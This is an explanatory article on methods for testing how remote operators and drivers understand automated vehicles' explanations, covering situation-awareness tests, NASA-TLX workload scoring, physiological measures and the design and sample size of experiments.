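Comprehension time means little without the accuracy of the answers, since someone who glances at the display and guesses will be fastest. For a remote assistant or ship supervisor who approves plans, spotting wrong decisions is the most useful of the four because it is closest to the job. But it doesn't test whether understanding helps people act. To test that, researchers have to let participants brake, override or reject, and count right and wrong decisions separately, as they would when measuring reliance.

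### Correct the scores for guessing

A person who knows nothing will answer about a quarter of four-option questions correctly. The usual correction is

Corrected score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (number of options − 1)

A participant who answers 14 of 20 four-option questions correctly and 6 incorrectly gets a corrected score of 14 − 6 ÷ 3 = 12, because someone who knows 12 answers and guesses the other 8 will, on average, guess 2 correctly and 6 incorrectly. An "I am not sure" answer counts as neither right nor wrong, so admitting that they don't know doesn't lower participants' scores.

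People can use common sense to rule out unlikely answers, but the correction assumes that someone who is guessing is equally likely to pick any option. A better baseline is the score of people who answer the same questions without having seen the scene. If they get 45% right, a score of 50% with the display is only weak evidence that the display helps.

Questions that ask participants to mark every danger they noticed need a different correction, because a participant who marks every object will miss no dangers. One option is to subtract the share of harmless objects the participant marked from the share of dangerous objects they marked.

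### The Munich windshield display

In *Catch My Drift*, Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018) measured both what people knew and what they thought they knew. At the Technical University of Munich, they built a simulated windscreen display that showed what an automated car had detected and explained the car's driving decisions. Thirty-two people each took four city drives of about three minutes, with the display on or off and in clear weather or fog. The drives included children running into the road and cars ignoring red lights.

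During each drive, the researchers paused the simulation several times and asked 12 to 15 questions in all, such as "Why did your vehicle just decelerate considerably?" They paused at set moments instead of random ones so that the questions would match the dangers. To keep participants from assuming that every pause meant danger, they also asked questions in quiet stretches, where the right answer was that there was no threat. A partly correct answer earned half a point. The researchers dropped any question that more than 90% of participants got right, or more than 90% got wrong, under every condition. After each drive, participants rated how well they could perceive what mattered, understand the car's behaviour and predict it.

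| Average | Clear, display off | Clear, display on | Fog, display off | Fog, display on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-rating (1–19) | 10.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 13.4 |

Both measures improved significantly with the display in both kinds of weather. But the test scores may overstate its benefit. When participants marked the threats they had noticed, the researchers did not deduct points for marking harmless objects, because people disagreed about what counted as a threat. A participant who marked every area would have received a perfect score. If the display made people mark more objects, that could explain some of the improvement.

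Self-ratings fell significantly less in fog with the display than without it, but the difference in test scores was not significant. From clear weather to fog, self-ratings fell by 2.4 points without the display and 0.4 with it, while test scores fell by 10 percentage points without it and 5 with it. Because both measures fell less with the display, the results don't justify concluding that it only made people feel better informed in fog. With 10 to 12 scored questions per drive, the difference of five percentage points in test scores is about half a question, which is too small to establish reliably with 32 people.

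The correlation between individuals' test scores and self-ratings is more worrying. It was 0.45 overall, but partly because both measures were higher when the display was on. In fog without the display, it was 0.58, so people who felt better informed generally scored higher. With the display on, the total self-rating did not correlate significantly with the test score in either kind of weather. In clear weather, people who felt they had perceived everything tended to score slightly lower, but Lindemann and colleagues calculated 36 correlations, and one or two could look significant by chance.

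This may be because fog reminds people how much they cannot see, while a display full of markings hides this from them, so they have no reason to look for what they are missing. Participants could not steer or brake, so the experiment does not show whether either kind of awareness would have helped them avoid a crash.

### Does SART measure confidence?

The Munich ratings were three statements written for that study, so they cannot establish what SART measures. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues includes a more direct case, an experiment in which transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. It involved helicopter crews working with uncrewed aircraft, which matches an experiment by Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) in *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*. That paper's abstract reports better situation awareness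 but does not mention that the measures disagreed, so a designer who read only the abstract would not know that the result depended on the measure.

The review suggests that SART may indicate people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. Endsley reached a similar view in a 2020 review of self-ratings. A few studies found moderate correlations between SART and tests with right answers, but most found no significant correlation. Self-rated awareness was also related to confidence, and SART scores were related to workload. People may also rate their awareness more highly after doing well, even if they were lucky.

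Another explanation for the helicopter result doesn't involve confidence. If extra symbols raise a crew member's understanding by three points but also make the situation three points more demanding, the SART total stays the same while the SAGAT score can rise. SART may also be less sensitive than SAGAT and miss a gain that SAGAT detects.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants how sure they are of each SAGAT answer and including a display that leaves out a pedestrian, so that some participants would be confident but wrong. Their SART scores should stay high if SART measures confidence and fall if it measures awareness. Until someone runs such a test, researchers have good reason not to use SART as the only measure of understanding, but it is too early to call it a confidence scale.

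*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT is the most thoroughly validated of these measures. It also reports that SAGAT was more sensitive, and better at predicting performance, than questions asked while the task continues. But all the supporting evidence came from reviews by Endsley, who invented SAGAT.

*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticises one of those reviews for using statistical significance to select and score earlier results. In a study of 30 people, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant. If the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.2, a reviewer who counts only significant positive results from studies of this size will find an average above 0.36. The link between SAGAT scores and performance is therefore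 probably weaker than the review implies. SAGAT can still test what people know, because researchers can check each answer against the simulation.

### A quiz about crashes and near misses

The content of a test matters as much as its format. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) tested whether text explanations help people understand an automated car's decisions. Eighty-three people each watched six 30-second videos of crashes and near misses, filmed through the windscreen. One group only watched. Another also read an account of each event, written as if by the car. A third could type questions to a language model that had the same information, and a fourth had both the account and the model.

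After each video, participants answered 21 multiple-choice questions, for example on the weather, the type of road, how the car had braked and who was at fault. The researchers scored the answers against experts' notes on each video. The table includes a correction for guessing. Seventeen questions had four options, one had three and three had two, so random guessing would get about 29% right.

| Group | Median score | Corrected for guessing |
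|---|---|---|
| Watched only | 57% | 39% |
| Asked questions | 58% | 41% |
| Read the account | 65% | 51% |
| Read the account and asked questions | 65% | 51% |

The written account seems to have improved comprehension compared with watching alone, though the paper's abstract attributes the improvement to interactive text explanations. People who could both read the account and ask questions scored significantly higher than those who just watched, but no higher than those who only read the account. People who could only ask questions did not score significantly higher than those who just watched. Over the six videos, the improvement amounts to about ten more correct answers out of 126.

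Asking questions may have helped so little because people did not know what to ask. Only 42% of the questions from the group without the account were directly about the events in the video. This adds to the case against showing reasons only on request, since an operator who has missed a cyclist will not ask about the cyclist.

The quiz also favoured the readers, because the researchers based both the account and the correct answers on the same expert notes. A sample account says that the car was at fault and had not rolled over, and both facts answer quiz questions almost word for word. Participants could therefore score well from memory, without working anything out. The correction for guessing is probably too small as well, because participants could use common sense to guess that a car in an ordinary near miss has not rolled over.

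None of the 21 questions required participants to predict what the car would do next or how it would have acted if something had been different. A fairer test would use questions whose answers are not stated directly in the account, such as whether the car would have braked on a dry road.

### What interviews can add

Interviews can reveal what operators need to know that researchers didn't think to ask about in a quiz. In *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset had navigators use a mock-up of a decision aid in a full ship simulator. The aid suggested a route on the electronic chart, either to avoid a collision or to keep the present course and speed, according to the collision regulations. Afterwards, the researchers asked the navigators how trustworthy and interpretable the system was, which parts of its reasoning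 they needed to see and how to improve it.

A navigator might tell researchers, for instance, that advice to hold course is harder to judge than advice to turn, because the chart looks the same as it would if the software had not noticed the other ship. A designer could easily overlook this, and a quiz score would not reveal it. But if a navigator says the advice was easy to interpret, that does not show they could spot a route that broke the rules. To test that, the researchers would have to include such a route and see who rejected it.

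The questions people ask can be as informative as their opinions. Before the quiz study, Molaei and colleagues had 17 people watch similar videos and chat with what they believed was the car, but was actually a researcher typing replies. The participants asked more than 300 questions. One asked why the car had moved into the centre lane. When told that a vehicle behind had come too close, the participant asked whether the car could have moved right instead. The video showed only the view ahead, so these questions revealed missing information that an operator would also need.

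Interviews do not show how common a problem is, because one talkative person can raise it several times. They also depend on memory, so operators may not mention a symbol that confused them for two seconds during a manoeuvre. Replaying the recording during the interview can help them remember. Designers can use the answers to write better quiz questions, then test how many operators get them wrong.

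### When the explanation does not match the software

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches how the vehicle's software makes decisions. If an explanation is not faithful, an operator can understand every word of it and still misunderstand the vehicle.

Molaei and colleagues' quiz study is an extreme case, because its videos came from a study of ordinary human drivers. The participants thought they were watching an automated car, but there was no driving software for them to understand. In one sample answer, the supposed car explains that it got too close to the vehicle in front because its attention was on communication. That may accurately describe a distracted person, but it doesn't explain how an automated car works. A participant could have answered all 21 questions correctly without learning anything about driving software.

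Some participants may even have learned something false. After the videos, they took a separate quiz about automated cars in general, and all of them wrongly answered that such cars cannot recognise a stopped vehicle in front. The language model was also unreliable on more general questions. Only 48% to 61% of its answers to these were accurate, compared with about 95% of its answers about the events in the videos.

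Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the fact it mentions. If the display reads "slowing for pedestrian", they remove the pedestrian from the simulation and run the driving software again. If the car no longer slows, the pedestrian was the reason. If it still slows, the explanation may be false, or the car may have had two sufficient reasons, such as the pedestrian and a parked van. Engineers can distinguish these cases by running the simulation without the van, and then without either.

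Suppose the display says "slowing for pedestrian", but the software slows for every parked van and has not detected the pedestrian. A separate program writes the explanation from the camera image. A driver who has read this message many times will give the expected answer to every question about the display, and will correctly predict the car's behaviour whenever a van and a pedestrian appear together. At a kerb with a pedestrian and no van, she will expect the car to slow, and it will not.

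To catch this, researchers have to score answers against what the driving software does, not against the text on the display. They also have to include scenes in which the displayed reason and the other possible causes occur separately.

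## Measure mental workload

Operators can understand an explanation and still do worse because reading it takes attention they need elsewhere. But an explanation can also save them from having to work something out. Suppose a supervisor wants to know why her ship is about to turn. Without an explanation, she has to check six nearby ships, at three seconds each, to find the one that makes the turn necessary. A label on that ship takes two seconds to read, so it saves her 16 seconds. If only one other ship is nearby, the label saves one second. If she already knew about that ship, reading the label takes two seconds and saves her no time.

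In their review of transparency experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which operators have more information to process but less to keep in memory. Workload mostly did not rise in those experiments, but an unchanged score could mean that both effects were small or that they cancelled out. In one experiment, workload fell when an automated wingman told the participant that it would support them and correct their errors. That message probably helped because it relieved participants of part of their task.

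### Too little to do

A lower workload is not always better. People monitoring vehicles remotely may check less after a long quiet stretch, as in Endsley's automation conundrum. In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton also proposed that people's attentional capacity shrinks when demand stays low. If they are right, a sudden problem could overload a bored monitor who would have coped with it during a busier shift.

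Workload ratings do not reliably reveal this problem. A bored monitor may give a low rating because little happened, or a high one because staying alert was hard. In 2008, Joel Warm and colleagues reviewed research on long watch-keeping tasks and concluded that they are mentally demanding and stressful. Researchers therefore also need to test what monitors notice. For example, they can stage a stopped vehicle with no alert early in a shift and another an hour later, then compare the monitor's reaction times.

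### How NASA-TLX works

Most researchers measure workload with NASA-TLX, the NASA Task Load Index. Hart and Staveland introduced it in 1988 in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*. They analysed how people rated ten possible contributors to workload in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to supervisory control and flight simulation. The final questionnaire has six scales. Three cover the demands of the task (mental, physical and temporal), and three cover how the person dealt with it (performance, effort and frustration).

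The operator rates each scale from 0 to 100, usually in steps of five. In the original procedure, the operator then compares the six scales in all 15 possible pairs and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator chose it.

The table shows invented answers from a remote assistant who has just helped a car past a blocked junction.

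| Scale | Question | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding was the task? | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding was it? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed was the pace? | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 65 | 3 | 195 |
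| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged were you? | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | | 290 | 15 | 910 |

- Unweighted score = 290 ÷ 6 = 48.3
- Weighted score = 910 ÷ 15 = 60.7

The performance scale is easy to misread because a high rating means poor performance. If this assistant had marked 60 to show that she did fairly well, her unweighted score would have risen from 48.3 to 51.7.

The weighted score is 12 points higher than the unweighted one because she gave the most weight to the scales she rated highest and none to physical demand. With other weights, the same six ratings could give any score from about 35 to 61. If one laboratory reports an unweighted 48 for its display and another a weighted 61 for a different display, the second may look more demanding even if the operators gave identical ratings. Some researchers add up the ratings without dividing by six, which would give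 290 for the same answers.

The unweighted score has become much more common because it is quicker and simpler, according to *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*. However, *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) warns that the weighted and unweighted averages can differ greatly in specific cases. *Cognitive tasks and combined statistical methods* defends the unweighted score by citing its strong correlation with the weighted score in the French version of the questionnaire. But a strong correlation does not make the scores interchangeable, because the correlation would be perfect even if every weighted score were 12 points higher than the unweighted one. The unweighted score is therefore suitable for comparing displays within one study, but not for comparisons with weighted scores from another.

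### What the total means

*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) challenges calculating any total. According to Research Collective's *The NASA-TLX and Human Factors*, one of its reasons is that effort ratings are not directly comparable with ratings on the other scales.

Averaging the scales assumes that ten points is the same amount on each. Suppose a new display lowers the assistant's frustration from 45 to 25 but raises her mental demand from 70 to 90. Her unweighted score stays at 48.3, while her weighted score rises from 60.7 to 66. Neither score shows that a 20-point drop in frustration makes up for a 20-point rise in mental demand.

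One defence of the NASA-TLX questionnaire is that it works in practice. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and described the questionnaire as reliably sensitive to experimentally important differences. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* offers another defence, that a concept such as workload need not correspond to anything real as long as it helps to predict. Both defences need evidence from the task at hand. For a remote assistant's display, researchers would have to check whether higher scores go with more wrong answers or missed requests.

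Such checks are still needed even though the questionnaire is popular. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference on human-computer interaction used it. Another review of CHI papers, *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, found severe problems in how researchers apply workload measures. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives the questionnaire only 38% on a checklist for developing scales, but that rating reflects how Hart and Staveland built and documented it more than how well it detects differences. Reporting all six ratings beside the total lets readers see whether the total hides changes in opposite directions.

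### Memory and the missing limit

Operators usually complete the questionnaire after the task, so they have to remember how demanding it was. If a driver takes over for seven seconds at the end of a quiet 20-minute drive, a single rating of the whole drive combines two very different experiences.

Asking after each episode reduces this problem. In *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload*, a flight simulator experiment, participants completed the questionnaire after every 20-minute phase. This took about 30 seconds, which is short enough to repeat, but they had to give six ratings and make 15 comparisons, so they spent less than 1.5 seconds on each answer on average.

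Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, developed a questionnaire for Level 3 cars that scores takeovers and automated driving separately. Drivers rate 19 statements from 1 to 7. Twenty-five students tried it after 15 minutes in a simulator, where they alternated three times between automated and manual driving. Their total scores correlated at 0.6 with their NASA-TLX scores.

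With only 25 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.8. The two questionnaires also showed no agreement on time pressure or performance. The lack of agreement on time pressure is a serious weakness in a questionnaire for takeovers, where time is often short. Mosaferchi and colleagues treat the average AV-TLX score of 3.17 out of 7 as about 45 out of 100, close to the NASA-TLX average of 41.8. But the lowest possible answer on the AV-TLX is 1, not 0, so the correct equivalent is 36. The separate takeover score is a good idea, but it needs testing with ratings collected straight after each takeover.

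Neither questionnaire can show on its own that an operator is overloaded. Kuo and colleagues note that NASA-TLX has no universal limit for overload, although researchers have published average scores for many tasks. The average workload for a task is not necessarily safe. A company could look for a limit for its own staff by gradually increasing the number of requests per hour in a simulator and recording the workload score at which errors start to rise.

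### A drone study with three scales

Researchers often change the questionnaire to suit their task. Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, asked participants to rate only mental demand, effort and frustration, on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven people monitored a simulated drone on a disaster mission for about five minutes, once with the ordinary screens and once with added guidance and prompts from an AI assistant.

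| Average rating (1–5) | Ordinary screens | With AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| Effort | 2.43 | 1.43 |
| Frustration | 2.86 | 1.86 |

The averages look clearly better with the assistant, but each is based on only seven answers. Frustration fell by a total of seven rating points across the group, and up to four of those points could come from one participant, who rated frustration with the ordinary screens at about 5. The paper does not report which version participants used first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Saha and colleagues ran no significance tests and advise caution.

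They left out physical and temporal demand because they considered these constant in a seated task that was mainly about communication. But the assistant gave participants more to read in the same time, which could have made them feel more rushed. The three scales could therefore show the assistant's benefits while missing one of its likely drawbacks.

The shorter rating scale also prevented participants from reporting small differences, because one step on a five-point scale equals 25 points on the original. *Design Matters* (2025) reports that the scale's visual design and the rounding of ratings affect NASA-TLX results. Researchers who want fewer scales should first test whether the full set adds anything for their task, as Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) did in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*.

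### Give the operator a second task

A secondary task measures workload without asking participants to rate it. They do their main task and a simple extra one at the same time. If they do worse on the extra task when using a new display, researchers infer that the display leaves participants less spare capacity.

The best-known version for drivers is the detection response task. As *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) describes it, the driver responds as quickly as possible to frequent signals that come at random times. Researchers record response times and the hit rate, the share of signals the driver answers. The task's international standard, ISO 17488, helps manufacturers test how much mental load an in-car display causes. Under it, a light or vibration comes every three to five seconds, and a response counts if it comes 0.1 to 2.5 seconds after the signal.

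Suppose drivers answer 97% of signals in an average of 0.42 seconds without explanations, and 90% in 0.55 seconds with them. The lower hit rate and slower responses both suggest that the explanations use mental capacity. Researchers need both measures, because an overloaded driver may ignore some signals and answer the rest quickly.

A slower response can have causes other than high workload. A driver who is reading the windscreen may miss a light at the edge of her view, even if she has mental capacity to spare. A vibration on the shoulder avoids this problem. Drivers may also concentrate on the signals and neglect the road, so researchers have to check that the driving did not get worse. The extra task can also add to the workload it is supposed to measure.

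With a signal every four seconds, a 20-minute drive produces about 300 responses, but a seven-second takeover produces only one or two. The method therefore suits long stretches of supervision better than a single emergency. In a control room, researchers could use a task that is already part of the job, such as acknowledging routine radio messages.

A second task can also show how a display works for a busy operator. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), participants helped automated vehicles while doing an n-back task, in which a person compares each item in a sequence with the one a set number of steps earlier. They rated their workload higher as the n-back task became harder, and lower when they only had to approve a suggested manoeuvre than when they had to draw waypoints or choose a new route. All the ratings stayed low to medium,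 so the experiment does not show what happens when an operator is close to overload.

### Eyes, heart, skin and brain

Researchers can record signals from the body throughout a task without interrupting it. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, consider such signals, especially pupil size, less biased than questionnaires. But Kuo and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on which signal is most reliable. Even a signal that doesn't depend on the operator's opinion may change for reasons unrelated to workload.

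| Signal | Usual sign of higher workload | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Wider pupils | Darkness, screen brightness, strong emotion |
| Fixations (how long the eyes rest on one spot) | Longer | More text, unclear symbols, drowsiness |
| Blinking | Less often during visual tasks | Dry air, tiredness, talking |
| Heartbeat | Faster and more regular | Movement, fear, caffeine |
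| Skin conductance | More frequent short rises | Heat, hand movement, alarm |
| Brain activity | More slow (theta) waves at the front of the head, fewer alpha waves | Muscle movement, drowsiness, closed eyes |

Pupil size is therefore more useful in an evenly lit control room than in a car that drives in and out of tunnels.

Combining several signals can reduce the influence of any one disturbance. García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, combined skin conductance, blink rate and face temperature into a workload index. Twenty people in Bristol, England, controlled a robot arm in Genoa, Italy, to wipe a surface, as workers do when taking samples at nuclear sites. Their average NASA-TLX scores were 52 with a joystick, 43 with a touchscreen and 31 with a one-click automatic mode. The index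 fell in the same order, and its correlation with NASA-TLX was 0.71.

This is promising, but much of the correlation may come from the large differences between the three ways of controlling the arm. If so, the index can distinguish manual from automatic control, but may not detect the smaller effect of an added explanation. Hand movement could also have contributed, because the skin sensors were on two fingers of each participant's dominant hand and the automatic mode required only one click.

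García Cárdenas and colleagues also estimated trust partly from bodily signals, and found that lower trust went with higher workload. If the same signals influence both estimates, some of that relationship may come from how the estimates were calculated. An independent trust questionnaire would test the relationship better.

### When the measures disagree

In one experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, participants fixated longer on the display when it showed more of an autonomous squad member's reasoning. In another, participants assessed plans for several uncrewed vehicles, and extra information changed neither their eye movements nor their NASA-TLX scores. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and displays differed. Longer fixations may also mean only that there was more to read, not that participants were overloaded.

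NASA-TLX can give conflicting results too. In another of the review's experiments, extra text seems to have raised mainly the ratings of physical demand. Suppose the assistant in the worked example rates physical demand at 40 instead of 10 after using a wordier display. Her unweighted score rises from 48.3 to 53.3, but her weighted score stays at 60.7 because physical demand has a weight of zero. The change would not appear on the three scales from the drone study.

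Another experiment in the review used two workload questionnaires but reported results from neither. Selective reporting could make explanations look less demanding than they are. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the main measure before the study and reporting every measure they use.

If operators make no more errors with a new display but report more effort and respond more slowly to a second task, they may be working harder to keep up and could start making errors on a busier day. In the simulator study by Kunze and colleagues, drivers with the heartbeat display took over more safely but reported more effort and completed fewer searches on the tablet. Fewer searches may be acceptable for a supervising driver, but a remote assistant might need that capacity to talk to a passenger.

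### Forecast workload with AI agents

Kuo and colleagues propose having an AI agent attempt a task and then predict the NASA-TLX ratings a person would give, so that workload can be estimated before anyone has tried the task. Forecasting workload with software predates their proposal. *A discrete-event simulation model for driver performance assessment* (2020) describes earlier models of drivers' mental processes, including one for estimating workload in real time so that automation could adapt to it.

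To test the new method, Kuo and colleagues had 162 people write emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did a basic version of one task, a more complex version, and a version with a needless burden, such as unformatted text or product names that appeared only under the cursor. The agents' forecasts were closest to people's ratings when the AI model took on the role of a person and carried out the task. The highest correlation was 0.834, for the chatbot task.

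This correlation probably overstates how useful the method is. It compares 54 pairs of averages, covering six scales for each of nine versions of the task. An agent could do fairly well just by predicting that desk work is more demanding mentally than physically. Designers usually want to know which of two displays is more demanding, and the agents were less good at predicting this.

| Average total, out of 600 | People | Agents |
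|---|---|---|
| Emails, more complex | 318 | 92 |
| Emails, needless burden | 308 | 112 |
| Shopping, more complex | 158 | 185 |
| Shopping, needless burden | 201 | 150 |

For both tasks, the agents ranked the two versions in the opposite order from people. The difference between people's ratings was clear for shopping, but small and not statistically significant for emails. The agents may have reversed the order partly because they overlooked the inconvenience of the hidden product names. Kuo and colleagues could bring the forecasts closer to people's ratings with a linear adjustment, but an adjustment that raises or lowers both scores together cannot correct their order.

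The agents did recognise that both altered versions were harder than the basic one, so they could help a designer find a confusing label in an early mock-up. They are less suitable for deciding whether a long explanation is more demanding than a short one in a cluttered layout, because this resembles the comparison they got wrong.

None of the three tasks involved a vehicle, a deadline of a few seconds or a long, uneventful shift. Unlike a remote monitor, an agent does not get tired or bored. Kuo and colleagues present their method as a way to improve designs before testing them with people, not to replace those tests.

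### Match the measure to the task

The best measure depends on how long the task lasts and whether the operator can safely answer questions or do a second task during it. The choices below are based on these factors, not on an experiment that compared the measures across all the roles.

| Operator | Main measure | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who supervises | Detection response task with a vibration | NASA-TLX after each stretch of road |
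| Driver who takes over on request | NASA-TLX straight after the takeover | Quality of steering and braking |
| Remote monitor | Detection of staged problems early and late in a shift | Short workload ratings, blinking and heartbeat |
| Remote assistant | NASA-TLX after each type of request | Time and accuracy of answers, pupil size |
| Remote driver | Detection response task during longer drives | NASA-TLX after each drive |
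| Ship or aircraft supervisor | NASA-TLX after each encounter | Response time to routine radio messages |

Tests of remote monitors also have to be much longer than the 15-minute trials in the Coventry study, so that researchers can see whether attention fades over a shift.

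## Design the study and read its results

Nobody has properly tested whether adding reasons to a risk display helps remote monitors. In six of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants only watched the automation. Only one of these six measured awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no differences.

Suppose a company wants to settle the question for its own monitors, who each watch five robotaxis. Their current display has a coloured border around each car's video and a timer showing how long the car has been standing still. The proposed version adds a line of text explaining the car's current behaviour. The monitor's only decision is whether to hand the car over to a remote assistant.

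### Change only the reasons

The comparison group should see the same video, borders and timers, but not the text that gives reasons. If that group saw only plain video, researchers would attribute any effects of the borders and timers to the text.

A comparison of interfaces is hard to interpret if it changes more than one thing at once. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people used camera screens, a vibrating vest, or both to monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone as other vehicles closed in on them. Comparing the vest and screens together with the screens alone is a fair test of adding vibrations, but comparing the vest alone with the screens alone also tests the effect of removing the picture. In the drone scenes, participants rated the demands of the situation at 4.7 with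 only the vest and 5.8 with only the screens. Scores on SART, the awareness questionnaire, fall as rated demand rises, so part of the vest's higher awareness score may come from participants having less to look at.

### Stage failures and wrong reasons

If the car is always right, a study cannot show whether giving reasons makes monitors trust the car too much. The company's study therefore needs scenes in which the car fails without detecting the failure and scenes in which its stated reason is wrong. Each participant could see 40 scenes with each display.

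| Scene | Number | Border on both displays | Added reason | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help needed | 24 | Amber | "Passengers boarding" | Leave the car alone |
| Problem the car reports | 8 | Red | "Road blocked by lorry" | Hand over |
| Silent failure | 4 | Green | "Following route", as the car enters a closed lane | Hand over |
| Wrong reason, help needed | 4 | Amber | "Waiting at red light", but the light is green | Hand over |

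A few of the 24 harmless scenes should also have a wrong reason. Otherwise participants could learn that a wrong reason always means trouble.

One score can cover the whole decision:

Score = share of cars needing help that the monitor hands over − share of other cars that the monitor hands over

A monitor who hands over every car scores 0, and one who makes no mistakes scores 100. A time limit, such as 30 seconds, keeps late handovers from counting as successes.

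Kaufman and colleagues used a good method to study wrong explanations. They showed each simulated ride three times, with a different explanation each time. One was correct, one described the car's action correctly but gave the wrong cause, and one was wrong about both. This design made the study less realistic, because 18 of the 27 explanations each person received were wrong, and an operator whose display was wrong that often would soon stop reading it. The researchers also had to drop three of their 27 scenarios because the car had driven imperfectly, for example above the speed limit. Asking a few outsiders to check the scenes beforehand would take less effort than dropping scenarios afterwards.

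Failures should come at random points in the session, unlike the stops without an amber border in the Coventry monitoring study, which always came last.

### Choose the participants and the setting

Twelve of the 17 experiments (71%) in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues used people with no expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. Only four used experts, and in two of those, both car studies, the experts were ordinary drivers. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

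Novices are easy to recruit, but they may find a display cluttered only because everything on it is new to them, as Wolf and colleagues note about their own participants. Novices may also gain more than working monitors do from being given reasons, because monitors already know that a car outside a station is probably waiting for passengers. But working monitors are scarce, and habit biases them towards the display they use every day.

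A reasonable compromise is to train novices to a fixed standard, such as judging 18 of 20 practice stops correctly, and then repeat the most important scenes with a smaller group of working monitors. Wang and colleagues ended training when participants said they were confident, without testing their accuracy, and acknowledge that this may have affected the drone results.

| Setting | Advantage | Cost |
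|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | Everyone sees the same scenes, and large samples are affordable | Decisions change nothing on the road |
| Simulator | Cars respond to decisions, and researchers can stage dangerous failures | More time and equipment for each person, so samples are usually smaller |
| Real fleet | Real delays, boredom and responsibility | Failures are rare, researchers cannot safely stage them, and no two people see the same events |

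Video suits this study better than it would suit a study of drivers, because monitors already work from screens. If the results are good, participants could next sit beside the monitor on duty and watch live feeds, but they would have no authority over the cars. This would be safe, but they would still not feel responsible for what happened.

### Vary the order of the displays

In the Munich interface study, Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that learning may explain why people finished faster with the adaptive display, which they always used second and in the same street scene as the first. This explanation is more likely because the displays differed only while the car drove itself, whereas, according to the paper, people saved time while guiding the car by clicks, when both displays looked the same.

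Suppose an old and a new display are equally good, but practice cuts operators' time from 77 seconds on the first display they use to 65 on the second. If everyone starts with the old display, the new one appears to save 12 seconds. If half start with each, both displays average 71 seconds.

Participants may also remember the scenes, so the company needs two matched sets of 40 scenes, each used equally often with each display. For studies with more than two versions, researchers can use a Latin square, which puts every version in each position equally often. Bogg and Birrell used one for their four fleet sizes.

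Even if the order of the displays varies, someone who has read "Passengers boarding" many times may guess the same reason later when the text is missing, which would make the difference between the displays look smaller. Showing each display to a separate group avoids this but takes many more people.

### Work out how many people to test

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually express that size as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.5 is a medium effect. For 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate numbers are

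- People who each see both displays = 7.85 ÷ d²
- People in each of two groups = 15.7 ÷ d²

For d = 0.5, this gives 31 people if each sees both displays, or 63 per group if each sees only one. An exact calculation gives 34, or 64 per group (128 in total). Showing everyone both displays needs far fewer participants because each person is compared with themselves, which removes most of the variation due to some people being generally better at monitoring than others.

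When each person sees both displays, d is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes in the monitors' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a medium effect (d = 0.5) is a gain of 10 points. How many fewer people this design needs also depends on how consistent each person's scores are across the two displays. If the scores were uncorrelated, the study would need about 65 people instead of 34 to detect the same gain.

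The true effect may be smaller than medium. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, recommends planning for d = 0.4, because large replication projects in psychology have found effects of about that size on average. This requires 52 people if each sees both displays, or two groups of 100 if each person sees only one. Another project repeated 28 published studies and found an average effect of 0.15, compared with 0.6 in the originals.

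A small trial run will not reveal the true effect size (d). In Brysbaert's example, studies of about 20 people produced estimates of d from −1.5 to 2.5 for the difference in vocabulary between older and younger adults. A trial run is still useful for finding confusing instructions. To set the sample size, the company should decide what gain would justify the new display. If that gain is 5 points, d is 0.25 and the study needs about 128 people who see both displays.

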